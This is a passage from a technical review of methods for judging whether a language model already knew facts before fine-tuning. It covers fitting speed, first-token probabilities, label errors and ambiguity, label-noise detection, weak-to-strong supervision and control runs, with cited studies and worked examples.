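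Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model in which training changes the attention to the name in proportion to

$$s_{\text{rel}}-p_{\text{rel}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{rel}}$ measures how well the information stored under the name corrects the model's current error, and $p_{\text{rel}}$ measures the same for the token that marks the question type. If the model has stored the fact only weakly, $s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$ can be negative, in which case training shifts attention from the name to the question type. All questions of that type share the token, so the shift affects all of them.

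A model could therefore fit "Edwin Wallock: actor" within a few steps without using or gaining any information about Wallock. The same process can hide facts the model has. In a simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, training on obscure facts reduced accuracy on test questions even though the model could still complete all the facts in the format used in pretraining. A model might be slow to fit a little-known sculptor's occupation, even if it had stored that fact, because it gives "actor" a higher probability.

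*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found a similar pattern, in which the models' answers moved towards the mix of answers in the unfamiliar part of the training set as test questions became less familiar. Ghosal and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Their theory suggests that newer models should be less prone to this on topics they know well but would still have the problem with obscure facts, where people most want to know what a model had stored.

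### Rules that the training set teaches

Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, compared arbitrary identifiers with identifiers that resemble the names they stand for. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 name-identifier pairs from each of three biomedical vocabularies, training separate models to predict identifiers from names and names from identifiers. They then tested the models on more than a thousand further pairs from each vocabulary.

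| Task | Trained pairs newly right | Other pairs newly right |
|---|---|---|
| Phenotype term to code | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% |

The Gene Ontology uses arbitrary codes, such as GO:0005634 for "nucleus". The model memorised most of the codes it trained on but learned almost nothing about the others. Gene symbols usually resemble the protein's name, and training on 200 of them helped with the rest. The model also lost some answers it had previously got right, which reduced the net gain on untrained pairs to 2.4 points from name to symbol and 7.9 points from symbol to name.

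Pericharla and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning activated knowledge from pretraining. A learned abbreviation rule could also explain part of the gain, since a model could use it to build SOD1 from "superoxide dismutase 1" without having seen the pair. The rule is a weaker explanation for the larger gain from symbol to name, because many names would fit the letters S, O and D. The explanations could be separated by testing the model on invented proteins, where only the rule can work, and on real symbols that don't resemble the name, where only recall can.

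To apply the hold-out test to fitting speed, a researcher keeps some examples out of training and records the probability the model gives their answers. If, after one epoch, the trained answers have an average probability of 0.50 and comparable held-out answers have risen from near zero to 0.45, the model made most of its progress without training on the specific examples. It may have learned a rule, or training may have made it better at recalling stored facts. Invented examples are safer because the model can't have stored their answers. If the probability of the held-out answers hardly rises, as with the Gene Ontology codes, a shared rule can't explain the fit.

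The same doubt arises when training changes only the prompt. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, optimised prompts on a set of training facts, which let them predict an additional 6.4 percent of the facts in LAMA. They asked whether the gain came from knowledge already in the model or from regularities in the training facts.

Even a false rule can speed up fitting. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that five language models learned associations between concepts during fine-tuning and extended them to new cases, even when the concepts had no causal link. For example, if most violinists in a training set come from Vienna, a model may soon answer "Vienna" for every violinist and so fit the Viennese examples early.

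### Answers that give themselves away

Teacher forcing can make the end of an answer look fitted even if the model couldn't have started it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives an extreme example. The model receives a graph with several arms running outwards from a central node, and has to list the nodes on the arm that leads to a given goal. After the first node of the arm there is only one way to continue, so the model can look up each next node in the list of connections. Only the first node requires it to work out which arm leads to the goal.

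Suppose the graph has five arms of four nodes each, and every node has a number from 0 to 99. A model with no information has a loss of 4.6 nats on each node, or 18.4 in total. After it learns to look up the next node, its loss is near zero on the last three nodes and 1.6 on the first, where it still guesses among five arms. The total loss has fallen by 91 percent, but the model picks the right arm only one time in five.

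Bachmann and Nagarajan observed this failure in GPT-2 Large, in a smaller model of the same type, and in Mamba, which has a different design. The models reached perfect accuracy on up to 200,000 training graphs, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as they would by chance. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed the arm it was on, even if that arm led away from the goal. The models had probably memorised the first node of each training path.

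The remedy is to score the first token at which plausible answers differ. That token is often the first in the answer, but if "New York" and "New Delhi" are both plausible, it is the second.

Recent experiments support this focus on the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on factual questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty was highest at the first token, and first-token uncertainty predicted errors almost as well as uncertainty averaged over the whole answer. For answers of at least two tokens, giving the models the correct first token corrected 40 to 50 percent of the errors in 13 of the 16 models.

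Some of these corrections could be guesses. As Sok and colleagues point out, someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. They paired questions of the same type and tested each question with the correct first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities. In the four models they tested this way, the wrong token changed the answer about as often as the right one. But the models' predictions of what came next were more certain after the right token than after the wrong one in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance.

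The models therefore seem to have known something about answers they failed to start, although clues in the questions may explain part of the preference. A low probability on the deciding token doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact, but a high probability on that token is still better evidence of knowledge than a low average loss, if the other tests rule out clues, defaults and rules.

### Easy and hard items of the same skill

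A model can use skills to work out answers it has never stored, and some answers take more work than others. Suppose a model adds numbers digit by digit, and fine-tuning gradually makes each step more reliable. If the steps are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer changes as follows (the reliabilities are invented).

| | Before training | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 |
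|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Sum with one step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Sum with eight steps | 17% | 43% | 66% | 85% |

The model usually answers the short sum correctly from the start but passes 50 percent on the long one only after epoch 2. Both sums require the same ability at the same level. The difference comes from example difficulty, meaning how much inference and how many exact tokens an example requires of any learner. Prior knowledge may widen the gap, because a sum such as 7 + 5 is common in ordinary text and the model may have memorized its answer.

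The order of the tokens matters too. The sum 4,998 + 5,001 is 9,999, but 4,998 + 5,002 is 10,000, so the last digits of the inputs can change the first digit of the answer. A model that writes from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. Bachmann and Nagarajan's task has a similar structure, and even models without pretraining could solve it when the researchers had them list the same path backwards from the goal.

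How fast a model fits one sum is therefore a poor measure of how well it could add beforehand. Comparing trained sums with untrained sums of the same length is more informative. If the model improves on both together, it is getting better at addition or at expressing an ability it already had. If it improves only on the trained sums, it is memorising them.

### Does inference count as prior knowledge?

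Researchers disagree about whether a model knew an answer it inferred from general knowledge. Poerner and colleagues doubt that their quiz contestant really knew Jean Marais's native language. Saynova and colleagues separate exact recall from inference from surface clues, and they cite broad agreement among scholars that guesswork isn't genuine knowledge.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) defines knowledge by behaviour instead. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one context, such as when given the source text up to the answer. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly across different phrasings and in both directions, for example from a person to a birthplace and back. The definition doesn't depend on how the model reaches the answer, so a reliable inference can count as knowledge. The guess about Jean Marais would still work if the question were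 rephrased, but might fail if it were reversed.

Specifying whether the claim concerns a fact or an ability resolves most of this disagreement. If the claim is that the model had stored Jean Marais's native language, an inference from his name doesn't count, because a model relying on the name would have said "French" even if he had grown up speaking Italian. This is the right standard for checking whether a private record was in the pretraining data, or whether unlearning removed a particular fact.

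If the claim is that the model could already add large numbers, inference is the ability being tested. Stored answers are then the confound, since a model can reproduce 7 + 5 = 12 without being able to add. The latent capabilities that concern safety researchers can also depend on inference. For example, a model can work out a dangerous procedure from general chemistry without having memorized it.

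Fast fitting is weak evidence for either claim when the answers are defaults or the tokens can be predicted from earlier ones. When the answers follow a rule in the training set, fast fitting supports a claim about prior ability only if the model could apply that rule before fine-tuning. One way to check this without training is to put a few solved examples in the prompt.

What looks like inference can also be recall. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examined a life-science benchmark that asks for predictions of the outcomes of development programmes. With no evidence supplied, the predictions were right in 84.9 percent of 238 cases. When the researchers asked for the recorded outcome instead, the answers were right in 83.6 percent of the same cases and matched the predictions 93.7 percent of the time. The recalled number of programmes also rose with the number in the source database (a rank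 correlation of 0.65), which general biological knowledge would not easily explain. Many of the apparent predictions were therefore probably recalled.

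## What do wrong and ambiguous labels do to the measure?

In real datasets, some reference answers are wrong, some questions have more than one right answer, and the scorer sometimes fails to recognise a right answer. So far we have assumed that none of this happens. When it does, a model can be slow to fit the reference answer to a question it could already answer before fine-tuning. If we treat slow fitting as a sign of missing knowledge, we will then count a known fact as unknown.

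### Labels that contradict a known fact

Suppose a training set lists Sydney as the capital of Australia. The better a model has learned that the capital is Canberra, the lower the probability it assigns to "Sydney". With $\eta k=0.1$ as before, the formula for a single example gives these fitting times for some invented starting probabilities.

| Training label | Starting probability of the label | Steps to reach 1/2 |
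|---|---|---|
| Right, and the model partly knows the fact | 0.30 | 14 |
| Wrong but plausible | 0.04 | 41 |
| Right, but the model lacks the fact | 0.001 | 79 |
| Wrong and implausible | 0.0001 | 102 |

Both wrong labels take longer to fit than the known fact, and the implausible one also takes longer than the unknown fact. Similar examples with correct labels can add to the delay, as in the earlier calculation where the first training step made a wrong label less likely.

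Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts as their Unknown examples, partly because they were concerned that revising a known fact would differ from learning a new one. For example, if the training set gives London as Barack Obama's birthplace, a model that has already learned Honolulu must revise that fact.

Related evidence comes from the opposite case, in which the label is right and the model is wrong. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models until the training loss converged. They turned each training response into a multiple-choice question and counted an example as unlearned if the model picked the right option in less than a fifth of repeated attempts. On average, 15.3 percent of the examples in ten datasets remained unlearned. One of the causes they identify is a confident false belief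 from pretraining, which they say makes convergence slow or unstable. Nothing in training indicates whether the label or the belief is correct, so a wrong label that contradicts a correct belief should be just as hard to fit.

This evidence is indirect, because Xue and colleagues measured the failures that remained at the end of training, not how soon the models fitted each example. The models also trained on free text but took a multiple-choice test, so the change of format may account for some of the failures. To check the role of false beliefs, the researchers pretrained the models further on verified texts about the disputed facts. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points on four benchmarks, but such texts would also help a model that simply lacked the facts.

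Models can fit some wrong labels quickly. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate students who make a particular mistake. The model needed 2,000 examples to learn to solve a type of problem correctly. It learned many of the mistakes from far fewer, though some took more. A student with a misconception makes the same error every time, so all the examples push the model in the same direction, whereas random errors have no such pattern. *Shape of Thought* (2025) summarises earlier findings that neural networks fit consistent patterns before individual errors, and notes that this extends to language model pretraining. Slow fitting is therefore a sign that a label is inconsistent with the model's knowledge or with the other labels, but a wrong label can be consistent with both.

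A model that eventually fits a wrong label may still keep the knowledge that the label contradicts. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small language models on four-digit addition and on two-step questions about relations, with some wrong answers in the training data. The models memorised the wrong answers but kept the mechanism that computes the right ones, and the memorisation relied on that mechanism.

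### Questions with several right answers

The Unknown example from Gekhman and colleagues, "Where is Benedict located?", is ambiguous. The reference answer, "Hubbard County", fits a small community in Minnesota, but Kansas, Nebraska, North Dakota and Maryland each have a Benedict too. The question doesn't specify which Benedict, or whether the answer should be a county, a state or a country. The paper's answer to a similar question, "Where is Paris located?", is a country.

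A model that had learned about all five places and assigned them equal probability would give the right county a probability of at most 1/5, for a loss of at least 1.61. If it also split each place's probability equally between the county and the state, the loss would be at least 2.30. More knowledge about places called Benedict can't reduce this loss, because the model lacks information about which answer the dataset uses.

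If the training set contains the same question with different answers, the loss has a permanent floor. When answer $a$ makes up a share $q_a$ of the labels for a question, the average loss on that question can't fall below

$$-\sum_a q_a\log q_a ,$$

which is 0.69 for two equally common answers. If the question always has the same label, the model can memorise the label over several epochs, so the ambiguity causes a delay but no permanent floor. By the single-example formula, the model takes 21 steps to fit "Hubbard County" from a probability of 0.2 and 31 steps from 0.1. It might need no steps at all for a village with a unique name that it knew equally well.

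The floor matters most for cumulative measures such as prequential code length. Excess description length is meant to remove it by subtracting the code length of fresh examples under the final model.

Gekhman and colleagues dropped questions with several correct answers, which made up 4.2 percent of the training questions and 3.9 percent of the test questions in EntityQuestions. The question about Benedict remained, so their filter evidently missed some ambiguous questions. People's names cause the same problem. Two questions in the dataset are about Bruce Smith's occupation and birthplace, without specifying which Bruce Smith.

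The model probably didn't know where Benedict is in any case. Its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, and none of the five places called Benedict is in those states. But exact match would also have marked "Minnesota" wrong, even though one of the five is there.

Counts by question type suggest that ambiguity has a wider effect. Of the 7,646 training questions of the form "Where is [E] located?", 7 percent are HighlyKnown and 40 percent are Unknown. For questions that ask for the country, the figures are 56 and 5 percent. Counties and districts are harder to guess than countries, but part of the gap is probably due to ambiguity, because "Where is [E] located?" doesn't specify how precise the answer should be.

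To reduce conflicts between labels in their training data, Xue and colleagues searched for pairs of similar questions with contradictory answers and had other language models judge which answers were right. If one answer was wrong, they removed it. If both were right, they put the two examples in different batches. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 2.9 points, for example from 82.3 to 85.1 percent for Qwen-7B. It is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the conflicting examples and how much from removing wrong labels.

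### Right answers that the scorer rejects

Gekhman and colleagues checked how often exact match rejects a right answer by examining 100 answers it had marked as wrong, half from greedy decoding and half from sampling. Ninety were in fact wrong, six were paraphrases of the reference, two were less specific and two were more specific. The researchers considered exact match accurate enough for their purpose, particularly because an answer that matches the reference is always right, though this holds only if the reference is right.

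With a sample of 100, the true share of acceptable answers among the rejected ones could be between about 5 and 18 percent. This share is different from the share of Unknown questions that the model could answer. Each Unknown question had 170 rejected answers, so if 10 percent of these were acceptable and spread evenly, every Unknown question would have about 17 acceptable answers. More likely, the acceptable answers are concentrated in a few questions for which the model keeps using a different name from the reference. Some acceptable answers also come from questions that count as Known because another attempt matched the reference.

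The fine-tuned models' low accuracy on Unknown test questions can't settle this, because the same scorer measured it. Fine-tuning teaches a model the style of the reference answers, so some answers that were paraphrases would now match them. It wouldn't teach the model that the dataset places this Benedict in a county rather than a state.

During fine-tuning, a strict scorer also makes a known answer look slow to learn. Suppose a model gives "USA" a probability of 0.70 and the reference "United States of America" a probability of 0.02. By the single-example formula, the model needs 49 steps to fit the reference, although it already knew the fact. If hundreds of examples use the long form, the model will learn this convention quickly, as it learns any shared format. The delay is longer when the reference uses an unusual name that appears only once.

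If the scorer accepts a list of alternative names, this problem no longer affects the epoch of the first correct answer. It still affects a slope or cumulative loss, because the training loss depends on the exact reference string. A researcher can calculate a separate loss from the total probability of all accepted names, $-\log\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)$. In the example, this loss starts at 0.33 if only "USA" and the long form are accepted, whereas the loss on the reference starts at 3.91.

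### How errors accumulate in the slow group

Even a small rate of label errors can have a large effect on the slowly fitted examples. Suppose a model knows 700 of the 1,000 facts in a training set. It fits known facts quickly if the label is right, and everything else slowly. A researcher who classifies all the slow examples as unknown will then include the known facts that have wrong labels.

If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, 35 of the known facts have wrong labels and join the 300 unknown ones. The slow group then has 335 examples, and 35 of them, or about 10 percent, are facts the model knew. In general, with $K$ known facts, $U$ unknown facts and an error rate $e$, the share is

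$$\frac{eK}{U+eK}.$$

| Share of labels that are wrong | Known facts in the slow group, if the model knows 700 of 1,000 | The same, if it knows 900 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 31% |
| 10% | 19% | 47% |
| 15% | 26% | 57% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, because when a model knows nearly everything in a dataset, much of what it fits slowly will be errors in the dataset. Ambiguous questions and unrecognised paraphrases have the same effect as wrong labels, so the relevant rate is the total for all three. The figures in the table are upper estimates, because a model may fit some plausible wrong labels quickly. If the model fitted only 60 percent of the mislabelled known facts slowly, the 26 percent in the table would fall to 17 percent.

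Human labels can have error rates in this range. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used several sets of human labels for the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The most accurate set, which combined labels from several annotators, had 9 percent wrong, and a set of labels from single annotators had 17 percent wrong. Curated facts probably have fewer errors, but the rate needs checking for each dataset.

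Random label errors affect the fast group much less. In the example with 5 percent errors, all 665 items in that group are known facts with correct labels. Random errors therefore mainly weaken the inference that a fact the model fits slowly is unknown. The inference that a fact it fits quickly is known becomes less reliable when wrong labels follow a pattern or match a mistake the model already makes.

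### Finding bad labels from training curves

Researchers cleaning datasets have long used slow fitting as a sign of a wrong label. They developed most of these methods on classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels.

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events, which occur when a network classifies an example correctly and then gets it wrong after a later update. Examples with no forgetting events are easy, and those with many are hard.

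In 2020, Pleiss and colleagues proposed the area under the margin. It compares the network's score for the given label with its highest score for any other label, averaged over the epochs of training:

$$\text{AUM}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Bigl(z_{y}^{(e)}-\max_{c\neq y}z_{c}^{(e)}\Bigr),$$

where $z_c^{(e)}$ is the score for label $c$ before conversion to a probability, in epoch $e$. A wrong label tends to have a low or negative value because similar examples with right labels keep raising the score of the true class.

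Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues proposed in the same year, plots every example by confidence and variability. Confidence is the average probability the network gives the example's label over the epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. A third measure, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the prediction matches the label. Mislabeled examples tend to have low confidence and low variability, meaning that the network gives their labels a low probability throughout training. But difficult examples with correct labels can show the same pattern.

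In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these cases. They split a dataset in half, trained a network on the first half until it classified every example correctly, and then continued training on only the second half. The second-split forgetting time is the epoch after which the network never again classifies a first-half example correctly. Networks forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare examples, which resemble few others in the data, slowly. They mostly did not forget examples from groups that are complex to classify.

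The similarity terms from the earlier calculation explain the difference. Many correctly labelled examples in the second half of the dataset resemble a given mislabelled example, and training on them pushes the network back towards the true class. A rare example has few others like it in that half, so training there does little to push the network away from its label.

Maini and colleagues randomly changed 10 percent of the labels, then compared how well different measures found the wrong ones. The table gives each measure's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5.

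| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch from which the network always classifies the example correctly | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Number of epochs with a correct prediction | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Cumulative confidence in the label | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| First and last epoch-based measures combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

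The measure in the first row is the closest to fitting speed counted in epochs, and it is much weaker than most of the others. Many mislabelled examples took no longer to fit than correctly labelled ones. Forgetting events do badly because networks often learn wrong labels so late that little time remains to forget them. Second-split forgetting does better than both, but it is not the best single measure on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, although Maini and colleagues describe it as outperforming the alternatives on all their datasets.

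Second-split forgetting is better than learning time at distinguishing why an example is hard. In one experiment, Maini and colleagues varied the sizes of subgroups in the data from 500 examples down to 32. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, but forgetting time hardly did. In another, they mixed simple digit images with the more complex images of CIFAR-10. Many correctly labelled complex images took as long to learn as mislabelled images, but the networks quickly forgot only the mislabelled ones. Removing the slowest-learned examples also reduced test accuracy more than removing random ones did, so the slow group contained valuable examples as well as errors.

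Learning time was also less stable than forgetting time. Its correlation between runs with different random seeds was 0.52, compared with 0.81 for forgetting time. Under the Adam optimiser, networks learned examples of different difficulty at about the same time. However, forgetting time depends on the learning rate in the second stage. The network forgets nothing if the rate is very low and may forget everything if it is very high.

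Later work on images confirms that mislabelled examples are easily confused with difficult but correctly labelled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that a network remains uncertain about mislabelled examples throughout training, but that this uncertainty alone can't reliably separate the two groups. Checking whether the predictions persistently disagreed with the label was more informative. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that detection depends heavily on training settings. A researcher who doesn't know which labels are wrong has no direct way to choose the best settings.

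### Tests on language models

Some of these methods carry over to text. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews labelled positive or negative, first on one half of the data and then on the other. They list ten reviews that the model had forgotten by the third epoch of the second stage, and all ten had wrong labels. One review, which read only "Lacks depth", was labelled positive. The method can therefore find real labelling errors in text, but the list doesn't show how many it misses.

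*DynClean* (2025) uses training dynamics to clean labels for names of people, places and other entities in text. The right cut-off between good and bad labels varies between datasets, so it adds examples with deliberately wrong labels and treats any other example as mislabelled if it scores as badly as these. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a smaller model, RoBERTa, to map texts written by language models by confidence, variability and correctness.

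In a direct comparison on nine combinations of model and text dataset, Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B to classify texts, roughly 40 percent of which were mislabeled, and then tried to find the wrong labels.

| Score | Information needed | Mean AUC on text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the label | Final model | 0.564 |
| Best other comparison score (feature margin) | Final model | 0.578 |
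| Label-swap score | Final model | 0.723 |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints | 0.760 |

Once a model had fitted the wrong labels, its loss gave almost no information about which labels were wrong. TracIn, an older method, measures how strongly a training step on an example would affect that example's own loss at several points in training, and adds up the results. It therefore keeps some information from earlier in training that the final loss lacks. In the experiments on images, the loss's AUC for detecting wrong labels fell from 0.980 after 2 epochs to 0.757 after 40 on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10.

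Li and colleagues propose a label-swap score that uses the direction of an example's gradient and ignores its size. It compares how each example's gradient is distributed over the parameters with the average pattern for each class. It then gives the example the label of the most similar other class and checks whether the pattern fits better. Fitting a wrong label shrinks the gradient but changes its pattern much less, so the mismatch can still be detected.

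These results don't transfer easily to factual questions. The models in these tests chose among a few labels, each with many examples. A fact such as the county of one village may have a unique answer, so there is no class average to compare it with. Second-split forgetting has a similar limitation, since few facts in the second half of the data bear on that village. The model's pretrained knowledge might make up for the missing examples, because further training on correct facts could lead it back to an answer it already had. If so, the model would return to its original answer when a fact it knew had been mislabelled, but would have no particular answer to return to for a fact it didn't know. This prediction needs testing.

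### Separating bad labels from missing knowledge

Cleaning methods treat slow fitting as evidence of a wrong label, whereas research on prior knowledge treats it as evidence of a missing fact. A researcher can't use the same curve for both purposes. In the example with 1,000 facts and 5 percent errors, all 50 wrong labels are in the slow group of 335. If wrong labels and unknown facts take equally long to fit, removing 50 slow examples will remove about 7 wrong labels and 43 correctly labelled facts that the model lacked. The model would then seem to know a larger share of the dataset, but the dataset would hardly be cleaner.

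The model's answers before fine-tuning are more helpful. If the model gives the same answer under every prompt and the label is different, either the answer or the label is probably wrong. If its answers vary widely, as they did for Benedict, it probably lacks the fact. Xue and colleagues similarly flag an example when the original model assigns a probability above a threshold to an option labelled wrong. Models can also be confident about false answers, for instance when a name suggests the wrong nationality, so someone still has to check the flagged labels against another source.

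The loss on the label isn't enough to detect this kind of disagreement during training. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 questions with their right answers and tracked the most likely wrong answer to each. The right answers became more likely, but the model didn't sharply separate them from the wrong ones. The loss can therefore fall while a competing answer stays likely, so it helps to record that answer's probability too. Researchers can also shuffle labels to make them wrong on purpose, as one of the control runs used to estimate how much of the speed is due to surface ease.

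### Labels from a weak supervisor

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) explains that label errors are unavoidable in the weak-to-strong training that Burns and colleagues studied, because the weak model labels data whose true answers it has not seen. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that strong models trained on these weak labels still do worse than models trained on true labels, and that the main challenge in selecting data is identifying which weak labels are correct.

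If the student already knows many of the answers, it should fit the correct labels first, so a researcher might be able to filter out wrong labels by keeping only those the student fits quickly. Advice to stop training early is consistent with this idea. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), Burns and colleagues recommend training on the weak labels for only a few epochs. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also warns that a student will overfit these labels if it trains for too long. But *Limitations of refinement methods* also proves that, in a simplified regression problem, training on weak labels does not converge to the true function.

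A student model may fit a weak model's correct labels before its wrong ones even without prior knowledge of the answers. The weak model presumably makes most of its mistakes on hard items, so its correct labels are mostly on easy ones, which any learner fits sooner. Suppose the weak model labels 600 easy items with 95 percent accuracy and 400 hard items with 55 percent accuracy. Suppose also that a student with no prior knowledge of the answers fits 80 percent of the easy items and 20 percent of the hard ones within two epochs, whether or not the labels are correct. The student will then have fit about 63 percent of the correct labels and 29 percent of the wrong ones.

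| | Correct labels | Fitted early | Wrong labels | Fitted early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 570 | 456 | 30 | 24 |
| Hard items | 220 | 44 | 180 | 36 |
| All items | 790 | 500 (63%) | 210 | 60 (29%) |

In the first two epochs, the student fits correct labels more than twice as often as wrong ones, although correctness has no effect on speed within either group. Nearly nine in ten of the labels it fits early are correct, so speed would be useful for selecting labels here, but it would not be evidence that the student had latent knowledge of the answers.

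These numbers are hypothetical. If the supervisor's errors were spread evenly over easy and hard items, difficulty would not create the gap. In practice, prior knowledge is likely to follow the same division, because the strong model has usually seen any fact common enough for the weak model to have learned. Correct labels, easy items and prior knowledge then occur together, so fitting speed alone can't separate their effects.

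Comparing items of equal difficulty would remove part of the problem, but even a student without prior knowledge can fit correct labels first if they follow a pattern, as in the experiments by Arora and colleagues. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) simulated a strong network without pretraining that learned from the labels of a weak network, its supervisor. With 75 examples, the student fitted every label and did about as well as its supervisor on new data. With 2,000, it did better than the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early and then got worse as training continued. These results show that neither fitting every label nor outperforming the supervisor implies prior knowledge.

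The supervisor's errors can also follow a pattern. Suppose a weak model labels every film review that contains the word "not" as negative. The student will see many consistent examples of this mistake and may fit them early, as Llama did with some of the misconceptions. If it does, the labels it fits first will include some of the supervisor's most systematic errors, and a researcher who keeps only those labels will reinforce them. Checking a sample of the early labels against true answers would reveal this. Even if nearly all of them were correct, the check would not show whether the student had already known the answers or had worked them out from the other labels.

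## Which control runs separate knowledge from surface ease?

A control run repeats the fine-tuning without the knowledge of interest but keeps the surface properties of the examples. If short or common answers make one group of examples faster to fit, they should do so in the control run too. A researcher can therefore compare the speed gap in the model under study with the gap in the control and attribute only the excess to prior knowledge.

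### The difference of gaps

Suppose the target model fits a group of Known examples in 2 epochs on average and a group of Unknown examples in 9. A learner that has none of the facts then trains on the same examples. If it fits the two groups in 3 and 10 epochs, the gap is also 7 epochs, so surface ease accounts for the whole gap in the target. If it fits them in 8 and 10 epochs, surface ease accounts for 2 epochs of the gap, and the other 5 need another explanation.

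With $T$ for fitting times in the target and $C$ for fitting times in the control, the calculation is

$$D=(T_{\text{Unknown}}-T_{\text{Known}})-(C_{\text{Unknown}}-C_{\text{Known}}).$$

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the knowledge, the target would have had the same gap as the control. Nobody can observe the target without that knowledge, so the reliability of the result depends on the choice of control.

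The answer also depends on whether one subtracts epochs or takes ratios. The target takes 4.5 times as long to fit the Unknown examples as the Known ones. The table compares the target with four possible controls. If knowledge has no effect, the fourth column should be 0 and the last should be 1.

| Control | Known | Unknown | Epochs left after subtraction | Target's ratio divided by control's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
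| Almost as fast as the target | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Slow on both groups | 8 | 10 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Half the target's speed | 4 | 18 | −7 | 1.0 |
| Three epochs late on everything | 5 | 12 | 0 | 1.9 |

In the first row, subtraction shows no effect of knowledge, but the ratio shows an effect of 35 percent. In the third row, the control learns in the same way as the target but at half the speed. The ratio handles this correctly, while subtraction makes it look as if knowledge slowed the target down. In the fourth row, the control spends three epochs learning the answer format before it makes any progress on the facts. Subtraction handles this correctly, while the ratio shows a false effect of knowledge.

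The formula for a single example shows why neither ratios nor differences are always the right comparison. In that formula, fitting time is a distance that depends on the starting probability, divided by the product of the learning rate and the example's similarity to itself. Anything that changes the learning rate or the similarity multiplies the fitting time, so it cancels in a ratio. A guessable answer has a higher starting probability, which saves a roughly fixed number of steps, so subtraction removes its effect. With $\eta k=0.1$, for example, a thousandfold higher probability saves about 69 steps, whether it starts from one in a million or one in a billion. Real examples combine both effects, so a researcher should report the results on both scales along with the four raw times, and treat an effect that appears on only one scale as inconclusive.

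A control can change either the learner or the data.

| Control | Difference from the target run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised model | No pretraining | Also lacks language |
| Smaller model or earlier checkpoint | Less capacity or less pretraining | May know some of the facts |
| Retrained model | Same pretraining without the facts | Very expensive |
| Permuted answers | Each question has another question's answer | Answers contradict what the model knows |
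| Question removed | Only the answer remains | The model can't memorise individual answers |
| Invented facts | Made-up subjects with real answers | Unfamiliar names |

### Randomly initialised models

A randomly initialised copy of the target has the same architecture, tokeniser and training data but no facts. Zhong and colleagues used this control to find the source of the gain from optimised prompts. They compared AutoPrompt, an existing method that searches for the best prompt words, with their own OptiPrompt, which trains a few vectors in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. They also fine-tuned the whole model. The table gives accuracy on facts that were not in the training data.

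| Method | Pretrained BERT | Randomly initialised BERT |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 51.9% | 19.8% |

With OptiPrompt or fine-tuning, a randomly initialized network with no pretraining got about a fifth of the facts right. It got most of these right by giving the most common answer, such as French for native languages, and others by using clues in the names. After fine-tuning, it named the right manufacturer for 70.2 percent of products. The most common manufacturer accounted for only 8.8 points of this, but many product names, such as "BMW M Coupe", contain the answer. For birthplaces, the network got only 6.4 percent right. Surface ease varies so much between question types that a researcher should calculate the difference of gaps for each type separately.

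AutoPrompt's 0.0 percent in the random network is misleading, because the method did exploit the training data on pretrained BERT. There, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95 percent of the time. Zhong and colleagues point out that prompts are harder to optimise in a random network, so this control can underestimate how much a method learns from the data. A low score in the control therefore doesn't establish that the target model succeeded because of its knowledge.

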